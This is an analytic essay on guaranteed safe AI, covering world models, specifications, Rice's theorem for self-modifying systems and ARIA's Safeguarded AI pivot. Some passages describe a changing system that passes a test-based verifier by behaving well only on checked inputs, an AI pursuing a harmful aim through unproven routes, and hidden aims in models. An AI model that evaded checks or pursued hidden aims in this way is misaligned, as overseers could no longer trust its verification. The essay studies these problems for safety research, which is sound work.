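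Even perfect equations would need accurate starting data. Dickson cites a project that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point, acknowledging that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from observation.

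Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that engineers do not have to model everything. Physicists already have equations that cover ordinary conditions on Earth, and engineers use simpler models with design rules that keep a system within known limits. Engineers can therefore design systems to be verifiable, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists.

The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both read an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro as requiring proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the proposal was much more modest, in that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and engineers would prove that the machine makes only those.

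This reply works because the proof doesn't have to model biology. Checking a sequence against a list is simple, and the model has to cover only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. The board still has to decide which sequences are safe, and a researcher who needs a new one has to wait for approval.

Ammann replies more generally that a world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. For example, a model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees may be enough for a safety proof. Over-approximations in reachability analysis use the same idea. The model also doesn't need complete starting data, because it can cover a range of starting conditions. Dickson's essay described advocates as seeking a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe commented that the proposal requires a known limit on the failure rate, which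 need not be zero.

A sound over-approximation is useful only if the system can stay safe under every behaviour it includes. If a traffic model lets the driver in front brake at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared, a controller can handle every case by keeping a large enough gap. But if a model lets the reader of a chatbot's answer do anything a person could do, the proof would fail for nearly every answer, because some readers could combine almost any useful chemistry with other knowledge and cause harm. A narrower model of people might allow a proof, but somebody would have to show that real people behave as it assumes.

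Readers raised this problem in comments on Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. The second reader likes monitoring a system for departures from the model, but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last objection is weaker, because even a valid proof depends on its assumptions. If a proof about a car's brakes assumes a dry road, a rain sensor can detect when the proof no longer applies.

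Monitoring helps most when the system has a safe fallback. Ammann describes a design that runs an advanced controller only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. A car can use full braking as its backup, but there is no comparable backup once someone has read dangerous advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for uncertainty about the model. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

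(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For the formula to guarantee 99% safety over that hour, ε must be below about one in 3.6 million. Only observation can establish that ε is this low, and the next hour might differ from the hours observed.

Another argument for optimism is that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a safety proof has to cover everything the model allows, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way. The AI system's knowledge of the world may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, which would make its predictions useful but hard to audit.

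### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model, a specification and a verifier shift the safety problem rather than solve it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to put that effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

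Replacing one problem with another is progress if the new one is easier. An approved list of DNA sequences achieves this, because experts can spend months on a question that a machine would otherwise have to answer immediately. With the filter on a chatbot's answers, the new problem is judging whether the classifier works, which is about as hard as the original.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a full specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid only advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking that would require reading a network's beliefs.

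Partial specifications avoid much of this difficulty and still rule out some disasters. Developers can prove that a system stays within specific limits without a general definition of harm. For example, a DNA synthesizer that makes only approved sequences cannot produce smallpox, whatever the goals of the AI system ordering the sequences, unless someone approves smallpox or bypasses the machine's protections.

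How much a partial specification reduces the total risk depends on whether the harm would be accidental or deliberate. Suppose a system could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.1%, and proofs rule out three of them. If the harm would be accidental, the total falls from about 1% to about 0.7%. But an attacker, or an AI system pursuing a harmful aim, will try the other seven ways, so the total may hardly change. Against a deliberate opponent, the proofs help most when they rule out every easy way to cause harm or when the opponent has few ways to begin with.

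AI systems can help people write specifications, but they can't decide what people mean. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents an AI tool that translates mathematical papers into Lean and stops and prompts the author to clarify whenever a statement has more than one reading. Only the author knows which reading is right. A policy for an AI system may have several authors who each meant something different, and the people the policy affects may disagree with all of them.

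Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder, in the worst case, than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. They also found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still be valid, since a theorem may have several proofs, but checking it does not establish whether the written argument is correct. The hardness theorem does not show that any particular translation is impossible, and people routinely translate short, clear statements correctly.

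Software developers are already running into the same limit. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had a Claude model formalise the company's own agent software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a real success but note that it does not establish that the software is correct. They think that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the mathematical examples also support it.

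### A theorem about systems that change themselves

A proof about one version of an AI system does not cover the versions that the system creates by rewriting itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that, for this reason, nobody can certify a truly general AI system as permanently safe.

The argument relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "always gives an answer". Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

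Gumbau Mezquita applies this to updates. Let P be the set of safe behaviours, and let Φ be an update that turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe.

Whether an update preserves a program's safety status is a property of what the program computes. Only some programs have this property, so Rice's theorem applies.

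The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same thing before the update, they also compute the same thing as each other after it.
- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe and remains so after the update.

The assumption about silent programs is not essential. Under many specifications, a program that does nothing is safe, and the same proof works in that case if the program stays safe after the update.

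The theorem's more restrictive assumption is that an update has the same effect on any two programs that compute the same thing. The theorem does not cover ordinary retraining, because two neural networks can give identical outputs with different weights, and the same training step can then change their behaviour in different ways. Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail. For example, if an update recognises one program by its exact text, makes it unsafe and leaves all others unchanged, an algorithm can predict the update's effect on every program by comparing texts.

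Developers can also avoid the theorem's assumption that the update makes some safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself.

The most important limitation is that the theorem concerns an algorithm that must work for every program, while a developer needs a proof for one. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that certifying permanent safety is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. A small example shows that this does not follow. Call a program safe if it answers every input with a whole number from 0 to 99. Let the update change answers as follows:

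- 0 becomes 1.
- 1 becomes 0.
- Any other answer increases by 1.

This update meets all the assumptions. In particular, it turns a program that always answers 99 into an unsafe one. So no algorithm can predict, for every program, how the update will affect its safety. But a program that always answers 0 will switch between 0 and 1 forever, and we have just proved that it is always safe even though it never stops changing.

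A more useful design would install an update only if it came with a proof that the new version met the specification. If the first version meets the specification and the checker is sound, then every later version does too, by the same induction as for an invariant. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this design and notes that the system has to wait for each check and must reject safe updates that have no manageable proof. These disadvantages do not make the guarantee impossible.

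Another theorem in the paper shows that a changing system can pass any verifier that only checks its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a serious problem for tests, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proofs about ReLU networks do.

The paper also argues that using one general AI system to supervise another leaves open the question of who verifies the supervisor. That is a fair objection to plans whose only safeguard is the supervisor's judgement. However, a proof checker can be far less capable than whatever found the proof. Lean is a comparatively simple program, yet it can check the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

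The theorem therefore rules out a universal checker for self-modifying programs but not proofs about particular designs, so Omohundro's advice to design systems that can be verified still applies.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and hoped this would build agreement to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

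In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this work to the tools themselves.

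ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. The first-round projects were to continue to their scheduled end.

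Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's 2026 plan also gives a political reason for the change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

These reasons do not include a failure of the original approach. In 2025, ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged". The agency has an interest in presenting the change favourably, but its account is consistent with the rapid progress in AI-written proofs that followed. The change is not evidence that the approach works, either. By cancelling the second round of physical projects, ARIA put off some of the experiments that would have tested whether world models are good enough outside software.

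Cybersecurity suits formal methods because much of the world model consists of computer code, which engineers can describe exactly. ARIA also cites the faster results in information technology and the growing capability of attackers. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems such as a helicopter. The effort such proofs required used to grow quickly with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that. ARIA's 2026 funding call sought one group of teams to build and verify security-critical components and another to attack them.

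Using AI to write proofs about software is useful, but it does not make the AI systems themselves safe. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but expects machine learning systems to remain better at many tasks, so people will still have to deal with their risks.

Under Ammann's plan, once AI systems write most of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to check those. The programme is therefore funding ways for people to examine specifications, find hidden assumptions and decide which risks are acceptable. Supporters of formal methods thus largely agree with Hatfield-Dodds that the remaining problem lies in the specifications and assumptions, but disagree about whether moving it there is worth the effort.

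### Sorting the gaps

The table classifies each gap as an engineering problem, structural for this method, or undecided.

| Gap | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and longer proofs for small controllers | Engineering | Verifiers keep improving, and AI systems can search for certificates |
| A fast method that works for every network | Structural, unless P = NP | Deciding these properties is NP-complete |
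| Proofs about a frontier model on all inputs | Undecided | Nobody knows whether manageable proofs exist for such networks |
| Models of machines and software | Engineering | Designers can set limits, measure departures from them and provide a backup |
| Showing that a model matches the world | Structural | A proof assumes the model, so the evidence has to come from observation |
| A sound and useful model of how people respond | Undecided | Broad models make most proofs fail, and nobody has shown that a narrow one is sound |
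| Specifications for narrow dangers | Engineering | Lists, permissions and physical limits already have formulas |
| Showing that a formula matches what people mean | Structural | A verifier checks only the formula it receives |
| A formal definition of harm or of a hidden aim | Undecided | Proposals exist for harm, but neither has an accepted definition that works for general AI |
| One checker for every self-modifying program | Structural | Rice's theorem rules it out |
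| Proofs that last through a particular system's updates | Engineering, if a specification exists | The system can reject any update that comes without a valid proof |

A safety case is still possible despite structural gaps. Engineers have always needed measurements to show that a model fits a real aircraft, and judgement to decide what counts as safe. But addressing these gaps requires experiments, monitoring and public decisions, none of which a better prover would replace.

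Research could settle some of the undecided cases. Proving a useful property of a deployed language model for all inputs up to a realistic length would show that size alone is not the obstacle. Researchers could test a proposed definition of a hidden aim on models they had trained to have one, although success there might not carry over to aims that arose by accident. A model of how people respond would have to stay accurate even for people who were trying to make it fail.
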